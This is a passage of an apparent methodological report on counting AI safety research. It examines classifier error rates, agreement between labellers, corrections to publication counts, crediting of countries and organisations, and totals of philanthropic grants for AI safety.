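On the validation data, the finished classifier had a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8% for safety articles. Its F1 score, averaged over safety and non-safety articles, was 82.5%. These figures imply that about 31% of the validation articles were about safety, that the classifier agreed with ETO's staff on about 85% of all validation articles, and that it mislabeled about 13% of the non-safety articles as safety articles.

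That 85% is higher than the 75% agreement between ETO's staff and other CSET researchers, probably because the classifier learned how one group reads the definition, though the samples may also differ. Another group using the same written definition could have produced a different classifier and a different count.

Some of the rules also use the publication year. If they treat recent articles as more likely to be about safety, that would be a sensible guess for any single article, but it would add some artificial growth to the results. ETO doesn't explain in its published description how much these rules affect the results, so it would be worth asking ETO before using its growth figures.

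### A language model

A language model can apply a written definition without thousands of labelled examples. ETO uses one for some newer subjects, including chip design, though not for AI safety. Silva and Oduro preferred a language model to keywords because it can use context. "Alignment", for instance, can mean matching human values or lining up two images.

They collected 69,290 main-track papers with usable abstracts from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. In the first stage, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek read each title and abstract and chose one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. They instructed it to choose safety or ethics when in doubt, since later stages would not reconsider a paper dropped at this point. The model put 3,172 papers in safety and 5,202 in ethics.

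In the second stage, a related model read these papers again with a longer set of instructions and scored how central safety or ethics was to each. Silva and Oduro dropped papers where that topic was a side note, which left 2,182 safety papers. The second stage could drop a paper but not move it to another class, so a reliability paper that the first stage had wrongly classified as safety could remain.

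| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021–22 | 16,935 | 126 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

The size of this increase depends heavily on the second stage, where the model judges which papers treat safety as a side note. According to Silva and Oduro, the first-stage share was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher in every year. They take this as evidence that the trend is real, and it probably is. But adding 1.5 to 2 points to both ends gives a rise from 2% or 2.5% to about 8%, so safety's share would have grown threefold or fourfold rather than thirteenfold.

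### How often two labellers agree

To check that judgement, Silva and Oduro gave a sample of papers to a second language model, Google's Gemma 4. For 85% of these papers, the two models agreed on whether safety or ethics was more than a side note. However, both models accepted most papers, so they would often have agreed by chance.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

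Kappa is 0 when two labellers agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. The first model accepted about 77% of papers, and the published statistics imply that Gemma accepted about 92%. Two labellers who accepted papers at random at those rates would agree on 72% of them. The models agreed on 85%, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72), or 0.46, which researchers usually call moderate.

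Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one label is much more common than the other. Silva and Oduro therefore also report Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and gives 0.79. Agreement was higher by either measure in the first stage, where the models decided whether to keep or drop a paper. They agreed 98% of the time, with a kappa of 0.89.

One author then labelled the papers on which the models disagreed. On the side-note question, she or her co-author agreed with the original model in 29 of 34 cases. On the first-stage question, the human label matched the original model in only 12 of 30 cases, and in the other 18 the model had kept a paper that it should have dropped. Nobody checked the papers on which the models agreed. The models may well make some of the same mistakes, because they had the same instructions and language models learn from much the same text.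 The study therefore has no estimate of precision or recall for its safety class.

ETO's 75% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.42, assuming both groups of labellers called 31% of articles safety research, the share in the validation data. At that rate, they would agree on 57% of articles by chance. People who had read the same definition still disagreed a lot about what it covers.

Roytburg and Miller report a much higher kappa of 0.925 for two people who checked 120 of their language model's decisions. But they also report that the two agreed on 111 examples, which is exactly 92.5% of 120, so 0.925 appears to be the raw agreement rate rather than kappa. If the two people each accepted half of the papers, kappa would be 0.85, and if they accepted most of them, it would be lower. A kappa of 0.85 would still be good, but the check covered only papers that had already matched a keyword.

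### Two studies of the same papers

Silva and Oduro matched 4,317 papers that Roytburg and Miller had also classified, so the two sets of labels can be compared directly. The table shows how Silva and Oduro classified the papers from Roytburg and Miller's two main groups in their first stage.

| Label in the later study | 2,091 papers earlier called ethics | 1,882 papers earlier called safety |
|---|---|---|
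| Ethics | 81.1% | 9.6% |
| Safety | 4.7% | 27.3% |
| Reliability | 4.5% | 31.0% |
| General machine learning | 9.6% | 32.1% |

The studies largely agree on which papers are about ethics, but the later study counts little more than a quarter of the earlier study's safety papers as safety. Silva and Oduro attribute this to the definitions. Roytburg and Miller told their model to count work on making advanced systems robust and reliable as safety, while the later study puts most of that work in a separate class. This explains the 31% in the reliability row.

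The definition doesn't explain the 32.1% in general machine learning. According to Silva and Oduro, those papers use safety words in another sense, as in "conservative" reinforcement learning, where a program learns to avoid actions that its data don't cover. If they are right, the earlier study misclassified most of these papers, but without human labels, it's possible that the later study misclassified some of them instead. Adding the reliability class to safety raises the agreement to 58%, still far below the figure for ethics. The definition therefore accounts for less than half of the disagreement.

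The matched papers include only about 680 of the 3,172 that Silva and Oduro classified as safety papers at the first stage. Some of the other 2,500 or so are missing because the earlier study lacked the 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML, and because a fifth of its papers could not be matched by title, but these gaps are too small to explain them all. A broader definition should have caught more papers, so the most likely cause is that the keywords missed many of the missing papers, despite catching 90.7% in the test.

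### Correcting a count for the classifier's mistakes

If the error rates are known, a count can be corrected without checking every paper. The papers that a classifier flags are the real safety papers that it finds plus the other papers that it flags by mistake:

flagged share = recall × true share + false positive rate × (1 − true share)

Solving this for the true share gives:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

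Statisticians have used this correction since 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and *AuAu* (2026), a test for authoritarian leanings in language models, applies it as the "adjusted count method".

ETO's classifier flags about 2% of AI research as AI safety, and its recall is 79.8%. Its false positive rate on the whole corpus is unknown, so the table uses several assumed values.

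| Assumed false positive rate | True share | Precision on the whole corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1.9% | 75% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 51% |
| 2% | 0% | 0% |

For example, if the false positive rate is 0.5%, the true share is (0.02 − 0.005) / (0.798 − 0.005), or 1.9%. If the rate is 1%, the true share falls to 1.3%. Recall matters much less. With the false positive rate at 0.5%, raising recall from 70% to 90% only lowers the true share from 2.2% to 1.7%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) reports that false positives also dominate the error for rare kinds of content on online platforms.

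The false positive rate in ETO's validation data is too high to use in the correction formula. It is about 13%, and a classifier that wrongly flagged 13% of papers on other topics would flag far more than 2% of the corpus. With this rate, the formula gives a negative share. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets the corrected share to zero whenever this happens, which here would imply that there is no AI safety research.

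The rate is so high because of how ETO chose the articles in its labelled sample. Many of the non-safety articles probably came from safety-related workshops or used similar language, so they were easy to mistake for safety research. Most of the corpus is much less similar to safety research, and a classifier is unlikely to confuse, for example, a paper about reading X-rays with one about reward hacking.

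This is also why the precision of 73.1% cannot be assumed to hold for the whole corpus. Safety papers are much rarer there, which lowers precision, but the other papers are easier to recognise as not being about safety, which raises it. The two effects would cancel out only if the false positive rate on the corpus were about 0.55%, and ETO's documentation does not show whether it is.

The formula also assumes that the error rates stay the same across the collection. Suppose the true share stays at 1.5% for several years, but words like "safe" and "aligned" become fashionable in AI papers on other topics, and the false positive rate rises from 0.5% to 1%. With ETO's recall, the flagged share would rise from 1.7% to 2.2%, an apparent growth of 29%.

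The correction stops being useful for very rare topics. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study that searches police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy, warns that when about one record in a thousand is relevant, even a very low false positive rate produces more false positives than real cases. Scheming and biological risk are probably that rare in AI research, so reading every flagged paper on these topics is better than correcting the count.

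### What to ask for

It helps to start with each source's written definition of AI safety, including how it treats borderline topics. Robustness, explainability and bias matter most because they cover so many papers. ETO, Roytburg and Miller, and Silva and Oduro all provide a definition. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, the conference tracker, also provides one, along with its full instructions and the model's reason for each label.

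The next step is to have people label a random sample of the collection itself. A simple random sample would be inefficient, since only about 20 papers in every 1,000 would be about safety, so it is better to sample flagged and unflagged papers separately. For example, if a classifier flags 2% of a corpus and people find that 75% of a random sample of 300 flagged papers are about safety, the safety papers it caught make up 1.5% of the corpus, give or take 0.1 percentage points. If they also check 1,000 random unflagged papers and find four about safety, the missed papers add roughly 0.1 to 1 point. The true share is then between about 1.6% and 2.6%. This method doesn't require assuming a false positive rate, and most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the missed papers, which studies seldom look for.

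A second person should label at least part of that sample without seeing the first person's answers. The study should report both plain agreement and kappa, since either can mislead alone. Adding a second language model is inexpensive, but it is a weak substitute for a second person, especially if both models come from the same developer. The conference tracker's share for 2025, 6.1%, is very close to the 6.4% that Silva and Oduro found, but this is weak evidence that the labels are right because both studies used DeepSeek models and almost the same four classes.

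Finally, it helps to know the result under another definition. Once Silva and Oduro release their data, anyone who prefers a broader definition can easily add the reliability class to the safety class. ETO's classifier only gives a yes or no for each article, so readers who want a narrower count than ETO's can't calculate one from its totals.

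## Calculating growth and share, and crediting countries and organisations

AI safety research can grow quickly for years and still make up very little of AI research, because the rest of the field is growing too. According to ETO, the yearly number of safety articles rose by 315% from 2017 to 2022. ETO's *The state of global AI research* reports growth of 121% for AI as a whole over the same period. Safety articles therefore grew to 4.15 times their 2017 number and AI articles to 2.21 times theirs, so safety's share rose by a factor of about 1.9 (4.15 / 2.21).

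ETO counted about 30,000 safety articles and 1.2 million AI articles from 2017 to 2022. Its posts don't give yearly counts, but steady growth at those rates would mean that safety articles rose from about 2,200 in 2017 to 9,100 in 2022, and AI articles from about 130,000 to 287,000. Safety's share would have risen from 1.7% to 3.2%, but AI articles would still have increased by about 23 for every additional safety article.

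The familiar 2% figure does not show this rise because it combines all six years. It also looks low, since 30,000 out of 1.2 million is 2.5%.

### Three editions of ETO's figures

ETO published a second post on safety research in 2025 and has since updated the Almanac again. The table compares the three editions. "Top-cited" articles are the 10% with the most citations in each year.

| | 2017–2022 | 2018–2023 | 2019–2024 |
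|---|---|---|---|
| Safety articles | 30,000 | 45,000 | 56,000* |
| Growth over the period | 315% | 312% | – |
| Safety's share of AI research | 2% | 2% | 3%* |
| Safety articles with American authors | 40% | 30% | 21% |
| Safety articles with Chinese authors | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Top-cited safety articles with American authors | 58% | 44% | 30% |
| Top-cited safety articles with Chinese authors | 20% | 18% | 16% |

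*Calculated from the figures for countries.

The 3% figure is a little firmer than the estimate based on two million AI articles, because the current Almanac also has a page on AI as a whole. ETO credits China there with 459,932 articles, or 25% of the total, and the United States with 261,681, or 14%. Allowing for rounding in those percentages, the total is between 1.80 and 1.88 million. The same method gives 55,000 to 57,700 safety articles, so safety's share is between 2.9% and 3.2%.

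The total rose by 15,000 articles between the first two editions. If only the period had changed, that increase would equal the number of articles from 2023 minus the number from 2017. With about 2,200 articles in 2017, there would have to be about 17,000 in 2023, nearly twice as many as in 2022. ETO does report an especially big jump in 2023. But steady growth of 312% over the period would put 2023 at only 13,600, which would mean ETO had also added about 3,600 articles to its counts for earlier years. The increase probably came from both a jump in 2023 and additions to earlier years.

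The fall in America's share from 40% to 30% is harder to believe. The percentages imply about 12,000 American articles in the first edition and 13,500 in the second, so only 1,500 of the 15,000 additional articles were American. If the data for 2018 to 2022 had stayed the same, America's share for 2023 alone would have to be about 14%. The shares of China and Europe hardly changed, so the ten points America lost must have gone to other countries or to articles with no recorded country.

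The next drop, from 30% to 21%, can't be a real decline in American research. The current Almanac credits the United States with 11,829 articles, down from 13,500 in the previous edition. The total should have risen, because the new period replaces 2018 with 2024 and ETO shows American output growing by 66% from 2019 to 2024. It fell because the data changed. ETO describes the new affiliation data as more accurate, which would mean that earlier editions overstated America's share, though missing affiliations could also have lowered the new figure.

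The 2025 post understates the change among top-cited articles. It describes American authors as dropping "a couple percentage points" relative to European authors, but the published figures show America's share falling from 58% to 44% while Europe's rose from 15% to 17%.

### The conference tracker

The rise is much steeper at leading machine learning conferences. Of the 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had accepted since 2019, the conference tracker's language model labelled 2,328 as safety research, using a definition close to that of frontier safety.

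| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The number of safety papers equals the number of accepted papers multiplied by safety's share, so its growth splits into two factors:

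growth in safety papers = growth in accepted papers × growth in share

111 = 4.4 × 25

If safety's share had stayed at its 2019 level, the conferences would have accepted about 40 safety papers in 2026 instead of 999. Most of the rise therefore comes from safety's larger share rather than from the growth of the conferences. The conferences also didn't become much easier to get into. They accepted between 20% and 30% of submissions throughout, though this rate is for papers on all subjects.

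The 25-fold rise depends heavily on the nine papers from 2019. If the model had found 14 that year, the share would have risen 16-fold. Starting from 2020 gives a 12-fold rise, and starting from 2023 gives a 5.5-fold rise. All of these show rapid growth, but a starting count of nine is far too small to support a figure as precise as 25-fold. The change from 1.5% in 2023 to 6.1% in 2025 is better evidence, because it starts from 101 papers and both years include all three conferences.

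The 2026 data don't include NeurIPS, which affects the count of safety papers much more than their share. Two conferences accepted nearly as many papers in 2026 as three did in 2025, so the rise from 744 safety papers to 999 understates the growth. The three conferences have had similar shares of safety papers, so adding NeurIPS would probably not change the 2026 share of 8.3% much. The share might rise slightly, since NeurIPS chooses its papers later in the year and safety's share has been rising.

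The growth is uneven across topics. Interpretability (657 papers), alignment training (457), adversarial robustness (298) and red-teaming (286) make up 73% of the total. Scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise systems whose work they can't easily check) has 164 papers. Control, which aims to keep even an untrustworthy model from causing harm, has only nine, so the overall growth is almost no guide to that topic.

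### A narrower denominator

Safety's share is higher still in a study of leading American institutions. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found that 1,178 of 9,439 generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025, or about 12%, were on safety and reliability.

The researchers chose five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington) for their significant contributions to the field. DeepMind, which is part of Google, is the only one based outside the United States, and none is a specialist safety organisation. The 12% therefore describes these prominent institutions and can't be generalised to generative AI research worldwide.

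Most of the papers came from OpenAlex. To be included, a paper needed an author at one of the institutions and a term such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer" in its title or abstract. OpenAlex had no papers from Anthropic, so the researchers also collected research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. They counted all of it, including blog posts, as generative AI research. They didn't collect papers from Meta's website, so Meta's count is probably too low.

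They then searched for a long list of words, including "safety", "bias", "evaluation" and "testing", which matched roughly half of the papers. A language model rejected most of these matches. The share is also high because the definition is broad, covering reliability, privacy and policy as well as alignment. The work would be hard to repeat exactly because the paper names the model as o3-mini in one place and o4-mini in another.

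One table in the study could easily mislead someone calculating the share of papers that are about safety. Its "All Generative AI" row lists 6,104 university papers and 2,157 company papers, which add up to 8,261. Adding the 1,178 safety papers gives exactly the study's total of 9,439, so the row apparently leaves them out. The correct denominator for companies is therefore 2,157 plus their 383 safety papers, or 2,540, which gives a safety share of 15%. Dividing by 2,157 would give 18%. The correct share for universities is 11.5%.

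The share for selected institutions suits questions about those institutions, such as whether companies devote more of their published work to safety than universities do.

### Crediting countries

A paper often has authors in several countries. ETO gives each of those countries one full credit, however many of the authors are based there. The alternative is to divide a single credit among the authors, as Strauss and colleagues do for institutions.

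| Authors of one paper | One credit per country | A fraction per author |
|---|---|---|
| One in Texas | US 1 | US 1 |
| One in Texas, one in Tokyo | US 1, Japan 1 | US 1/2, Japan 1/2 |
| Two in Texas, one in Tokyo | US 1, Japan 1 | US 2/3, Japan 1/3 |

Full credits show how many papers a country took part in, but summing them across countries overstates the world total. Fractional credits come closer to showing how much each country contributed, though they assume that every author did the same amount of work.

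More collaboration between countries can look like growth under ETO's rule. Suppose American researchers write 50 papers in one year and Japanese researchers write another 50. The next year, they write 100 papers, all jointly. Each country's count doubles to 100 even though the total is unchanged. If credit were split by share of authors, and each paper had equal numbers of authors from both countries, each country's count would stay at 50.

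A country's share of safety research also depends on how much AI research it produces. The share of its own AI papers that are about safety is more useful for judging its priorities. Semafor reports that safety papers made up 5% of 172,621 American AI papers and 1% of Chinese AI papers from 2017 to 2021. The current Almanac's figures allow the same calculation for 2019 to 2024.

| Country | Safety articles | Growth in safety | Growth in all AI | Safety's share of the country's AI articles |
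|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 35% | 4.5% |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 119% | 1.5% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 43% | 3.9% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 48% | 3.2% |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 212% | 1.2% |

AI safety research grew faster than AI research as a whole in all five countries. India's growth rate looks very high because it started with so few articles. At a steady rate, its output would have risen from about 65 articles in 2019 to about 1,000 in 2024. America's growth of 66% would have added roughly the same number of articles.

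The Almanac's lack of Chinese-language papers distorts China's 1.5% figure only if Chinese researchers publish a larger or smaller share of their safety work in Chinese than of their other AI work. Nobody can check this with the Almanac's data.

#### Missing affiliations

Papers with no recorded affiliation cause a different error. ETO still counts them in its total, which lowers the apparent share of the countries that produced them.

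OpenAlex, one of ETO's sources, has recently lost many affiliations. *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex* (Jahn, 2025) examined over 13 million articles in journals from 25 publishers. In the September 2025 copy of OpenAlex, 95% of articles published in 2023 named an institution, compared with 61% of those published in 2025. In a copy made after OpenAlex's rewrite, the figures were 84% and 54%. If a country wrote 30% of the articles every year and lost affiliations at the average rate, its share of all articles in the September copy would appear to fall from 28.5% to 18.3%.

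The losses differed by publisher, however. The newer copy listed an institution for only 6.3% of Elsevier's articles from 2025, while the number of Wiley articles with an institution stayed stable between the copies. Jahn attributes the problem partly to publishers that don't supply affiliations to Crossref and partly to technical faults at OpenAlex. Countries whose researchers publish more with Elsevier will lose more credit. Dividing a country's count by the number of articles with a known country corrects for the average loss but not for this bias, so a study should also report how many articles have no known country in each year.

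Preprints have had the same weakness. COMET (2026), a research metadata project, trained a small language model to extract affiliations from arXiv papers. It describes the result as the first open set of author affiliations for all of arXiv, as of December 2025. If the extracted affiliations are accurate, they could make it much easier to credit safety research that appears only as a preprint.

### Crediting organisations

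The rule for crediting papers to organisations can change which organisation ranks first. The conference tracker lists 42 safety papers led by Google DeepMind but 107 with at least one Google DeepMind author. Google DeepMind ranks third by papers led, behind the mentoring programme MATS (48) and the Montreal institute Mila (46). By papers with at least one affiliated author, it is well ahead of OpenAI (74) and Anthropic (51).

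The rule for papers led credits a company only if its own authors led the work, but it can credit a fellowship programme such as MATS even if the paper mentions it only in the acknowledgements. The compilers say their lenient treatment of non-company organisations also gave Mila credit for some papers that its members had only co-written or mentored. The ranking therefore can't show that MATS or Mila leads more safety research than Google DeepMind. Counting any affiliation treats organisations more equally, but it gives a company full credit for a paper with one employee among ten university authors.

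Fractional counting avoids both problems. In the study by Strauss and colleagues, it also shifts credit towards companies. The universities have 795 safety papers and the companies 383 when each paper counts in full, compared with 438 and 255 under fractional counting. The ratio of university to company papers falls from 2.1 to 1.7 because company staff make up a larger share of the author list on their papers than university staff do on theirs.

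The researchers assign an author with several employers to only one of them. If one is among the eleven institutions in the study, it gets all of that author's credit. A professor who works at Stanford and a university outside the study would count only for Stanford. This rule slightly inflates the output of the eleven institutions.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have more citations for safety research than any of the six universities, though only Google DeepMind has more papers. But a single missing record can greatly change citation totals. Strauss and colleagues note that their data apparently lack an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations. OpenAI's total for all its generative AI research in the study is only 17,709.

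Organisation names also need checking. ETO doesn't combine parts of an organisation with their parent, so it may count papers from "Google Research" and "Google Cloud Services" separately. In ETO's 2025 post, Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford produced the most safety articles. In the current Almanac, Carnegie Mellon leads with 646 articles, followed by Tsinghua University with 588 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 494. Between these editions, ETO changed how it matches affiliations to organisations, so the new ranking doesn't show that Google cut back its safety research.

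#### Papers from outside the safety organisations

The conference tracker also checks authors' affiliations and acknowledgements for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. Five of the nine safety papers had such a link in 2019, compared with 150 of 954 (16%) in 2026. The 2026 figure excludes 45 papers whose full text the compilers could not retrieve.

Five out of nine is too small a sample to compare with 16%, so a better comparison combines all the earlier years. The compilers could retrieve the text of roughly 2,300 papers, of which about 600 had a link. Excluding the later papers leaves about 450 out of 1,350 for 2019 to 2025, or a third. The share with a link has roughly halved, which supports the compilers' view that most of the growth comes from researchers outside the established safety organisations.

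Part of the decline could come from the list. If the list lacks newer organisations, their papers count as unconnected, and this error grows over time. The compilers also estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations with organisations on the list. These misses are too few to explain the decline, because even if they were all in 2026, the share of papers with a link that year would be only about 23%.

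Acknowledgements are weak evidence of how much a funder contributed. Open Philanthropy is acknowledged in 120 papers, compared with 10 for the next philanthropic funder, but an acknowledgement may be for a full salary or for a small amount of computing time.

### How false trends arise

Incomplete data for recent years make growth look too slow, but they can make safety's share look too high. Suppose a year has 200,000 AI preprints, of which 4% are about safety, and 200,000 journal articles, of which 2% are. The true share is 3%. If the database has all of the preprints but only half of the journal articles, the share appears to be 3.3%. This figure falls as the database adds the missing articles, so a later edition may seem to show that safety research has declined relative to other AI research.

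Adding venues to a corpus can also create apparent growth. If a corpus gains an AI ethics conference in 2024, the number of papers that fit a broad definition of safety will rise that year even if no researcher has changed subject. The simplest check is to recalculate the trend using only venues that the corpus covers in every year. The conference tracker passes this check up to 2025.

Changes between editions are easy to miss when a dataset keeps nearly the same name. Our World in Data's *Scholarly publications in artificial intelligence* (2025) republishes CSET's counts by country for 2015 to 2023. Its description mentions publications in English and Chinese, including books and theses. The next edition, *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026), covers 2016 to 2024 and includes only articles with an English title or abstract. Someone who added the new edition's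 2024 figures to the old series could easily mistake the change in coverage for a collapse in Chinese AI research.

Changes in vocabulary are harder to detect. In the conference tracker, adversarial robustness was the largest safety topic from 2020 to 2022, interpretability overtook it in 2023, and scheming and monitoring grew from almost no papers. Much of this is new research, but some may be older work under a new name. The tracker applies a definition from 2026 to papers from 2019, when a researcher might have described a badly chosen reward as an engineering problem without mentioning safety or alignment. If the language model missed such papers, the starting count is too low and the measured growth is too high.

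ETO's figures may instead understate growth. Its safety classifier relies partly on keywords, and ETO's change log lists no retraining of it. If the keywords don't include newer terms such as "jailbreak" (a prompt that gets a model to break its rules), the classifier will miss a larger share of recent papers than of older ones.

Checking for either error would require people to label samples from an early year and a late year without seeing the dates. The two years may need different corrections. For example, if the tracker found 60% of the safety papers in 2019 and 90% in 2026, with no false positives in either year, the true counts would be 15 and 1,110. Safety's share would have risen 17-fold rather than 25-fold.

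## Adding up philanthropic grants

Most large philanthropic funders publish at least some of their grants, but they update their lists slowly, so totals for recent years can be too low. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest from an online grants platform, reports figures from the public databases of Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder. In autumn 2026, the databases showed $286.9 million for 2026 so far from the two funds that support AI safety, compared with $409.3 million for 2025.

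Giving was rising fast, even though the databases appear to show a cut. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the organisation committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people for the field) in August 2026 alone, more than the databases showed for the whole year.

### The records

| Record | Who maintains it | What the amounts are | Delay or known gap |
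|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's databases | The funder | Grants awarded | Usually a few months, and some grants never appear |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) round pages | The funder | Recommended grants | Amounts can change after the announcement |
| Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) grants | EA Funds, its parent | Grants made | About 14% of the all-time total is missing |
| Longview Philanthropy's totals | The funder | Money it directed for donors | Scattered across posts and job advertisements |
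| Future of Life Institute grants page | The funder | Grants for the year | The 2025 list appeared in July 2026 |
| US tax filings (Form 990) | The US tax authority | Mostly payments | Often more than a year |
| Trace | Manifund | Grants from over 20 sources, plus estimates | Depends on the source |

Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants* says that the organization withholds a few grants because publishing them could endanger the recipient or make the work less effective. It sometimes waits for recipients to announce their grants, and it may combine similar grants into one entry. Counting entries in its grants database is therefore a poor way to count its grants. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) mentions more than 200 grants for technical AI safety, but the database lists only 189 for 2025 in the whole AI fund, which also pays for policy work.

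The LTFF made small grants, many of them to individuals, until it closed in August 2026. Its public database lists 700 grants worth $30.6 million, while a chart in EA Funds' data shows 823 worth $35.5 million. The two sources' totals for 2025 match to the dollar, so the gap comes from other years.

Tax filings are a good check on what American funders paid. They don't cover foreign funders such as Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit. Manifund expects Macroscopic to give up to $100 million in 2026.

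Compilations save work but carry over the faults of their sources. Manifund's *Trace*, a database launched in August 2026, combines funders' lists, tax filings and recipients' own disclosures. It also uses the Donations List Website, an older compilation by Vipul Naik, who asks users to treat his data as preliminary and not fully vetted. AI assigns most of Trace's cause-area labels. Trace includes rough lump sums, marked as estimates, for funders that don't report their grants. It itemises only 9% of the money it attributes to the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), which pays for urgent projects.

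Manifund's bulletin is a better starting point for a yearly total because its notes explain where each number comes from. It doesn't print a total, but its figures for 2025 add up to about $566 million:

| Funder | 2025, $ million |
|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409.3 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 |
| SFF | 35 |
| Macroscopic | 30 |
| AISTOF | 15 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 |
| Manifund | 5.9 |
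| LTFF | 1.2 |
| Total | 566.4 |

Coefficient accounts for 72% of this, so a modest error in its figure affects the total more than leaving out a small funder. The remaining work is to check what the $566 million includes.

### Setting the scope

Coefficient's $409.3 million combines $324.3 million from its Navigating Transformative AI Fund with $85.0 million from its GCR Opportunities Fund. GCR stands for global catastrophic risks, which include engineered pandemics as well as AI, so counting all of the second fund as AI safety overstates the total.

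Leaving out Coefficient's category for building capacity to work on catastrophic risks would probably exclude some real AI safety funding. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*, a copy of a Coefficient entry, describes a grant of about $1.04 million in January 2025 for a programme that trains engineers to work on AI alignment. Coefficient filed the grant under that category, not under AI.

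The category labels on grants can mislead. The Packard Foundation, a large American funder with many interests, made two grants to support the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading scientists from around the world. Its *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* page lists $300,000 in 2025 under "Special Initiatives" and $150,000 in 2026 under "Just Societies, Democracy, Rights, and Governance".

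Neither label mentions AI. This funding halved in 2026, but someone who looked only at the first label would see it disappear that year, and someone who looked only at the second would see it begin. Longterm Wiki's *Safe AI Forum* shows that Coefficient supports the same recipient but files its grants under AI. A compiler who relied on funders' labels would count Coefficient's support for this organisation and miss the other foundation's.

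It is safer to search grant descriptions for relevant terms, then search every funder's list for the recipients found that way. Organisations that do several things are still hard to classify. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) categorised the organisations SFF recommended for funding based on a brief look at their websites, and put about 86% of the money in AI. Counting only that share would reduce SFF's $35 million to about $30 million. A grant for one project at a mixed organisation could still end up in the wrong category.

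### Award, commitment or payment

A funder may announce a grant in one year, sign the agreement in the next and pay it in instalments after that, so totals depend on which of these dates is used. Manifund cites a September 2026 report in *Inside Philanthropy* that the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had announced commitments of $815 million across all its programmes, approved agreements for more than $750 million, and paid out nearly $200 million. The foundation has not published a list of its AI grants, so outsiders cannot calculate these three figures for AI safety.

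SFF's amounts are recommendations, which come at an even earlier stage of the grant process. It recommended $64.58 million in its main 2026 round and revised this to $63.13 million within about two weeks. It also withdrew an announced recommendation, although the recipient had already received a smaller, faster grant.

The award date is usually best for studying funders' priorities, and it's the one most lists provide. Payments are better for estimating how much researchers had to spend in a year. A total that mixes the two is hard to interpret. Manifund's figures mix them because Manifund has to use whatever each funder discloses.

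### Grants that last several years

In September 2025, Coefficient recommended $28,675,000 over three years for FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI*. There are at least three ways to assign this money to years. The last row of the table assumes that the grant started in September 2025 and pays the same amount each month.

| Method | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
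| All in the year of the award | $28.7m | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal parts over three calendar years | $9.6m | $9.6m | $9.6m | 0 |
| Equal monthly amounts | $3.2m | $9.6m | $9.6m | $6.4m |

The first method counts nine times as much funding for FAR.AI in 2025 as the last method does. Two other grants from Coefficient in 2025 raise the same problem. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, received $25.6 million over three years, and Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* records $11.5 million over two years for that think tank. Dividing all three grants equally among calendar years would move $42 million out of 2025. A complete calculation would also move parts of earlier grants into 2025, so the net change would be smaller.

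The effect will be larger for 2026. Coefficient's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical research laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. If Coefficient makes fewer such grants in 2027, a chart of grants by award date will show a fall in funding even while both organisations are spending more than before.

### Money that passes through several funders

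Manifund's expected figures for 2026 contain the clearest example of regranting causing money to be counted twice. They list $45 million for Lightcone Commons, a new platform through which several donors fund projects, and $4 million for the LTFF and its successor, the Transformative AI Fund. When the LTFF closed, it had about $3.7 million left and planned to give around $2 million to projects through Lightcone Commons. That $2 million appears in both rows, so together they represent about $47 million rather than $49 million.

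A similar but smaller overlap occurs in 2025. AISTOF made $1.75 million in grants through Manifund's platform, so both organisations probably include this money in their figures.

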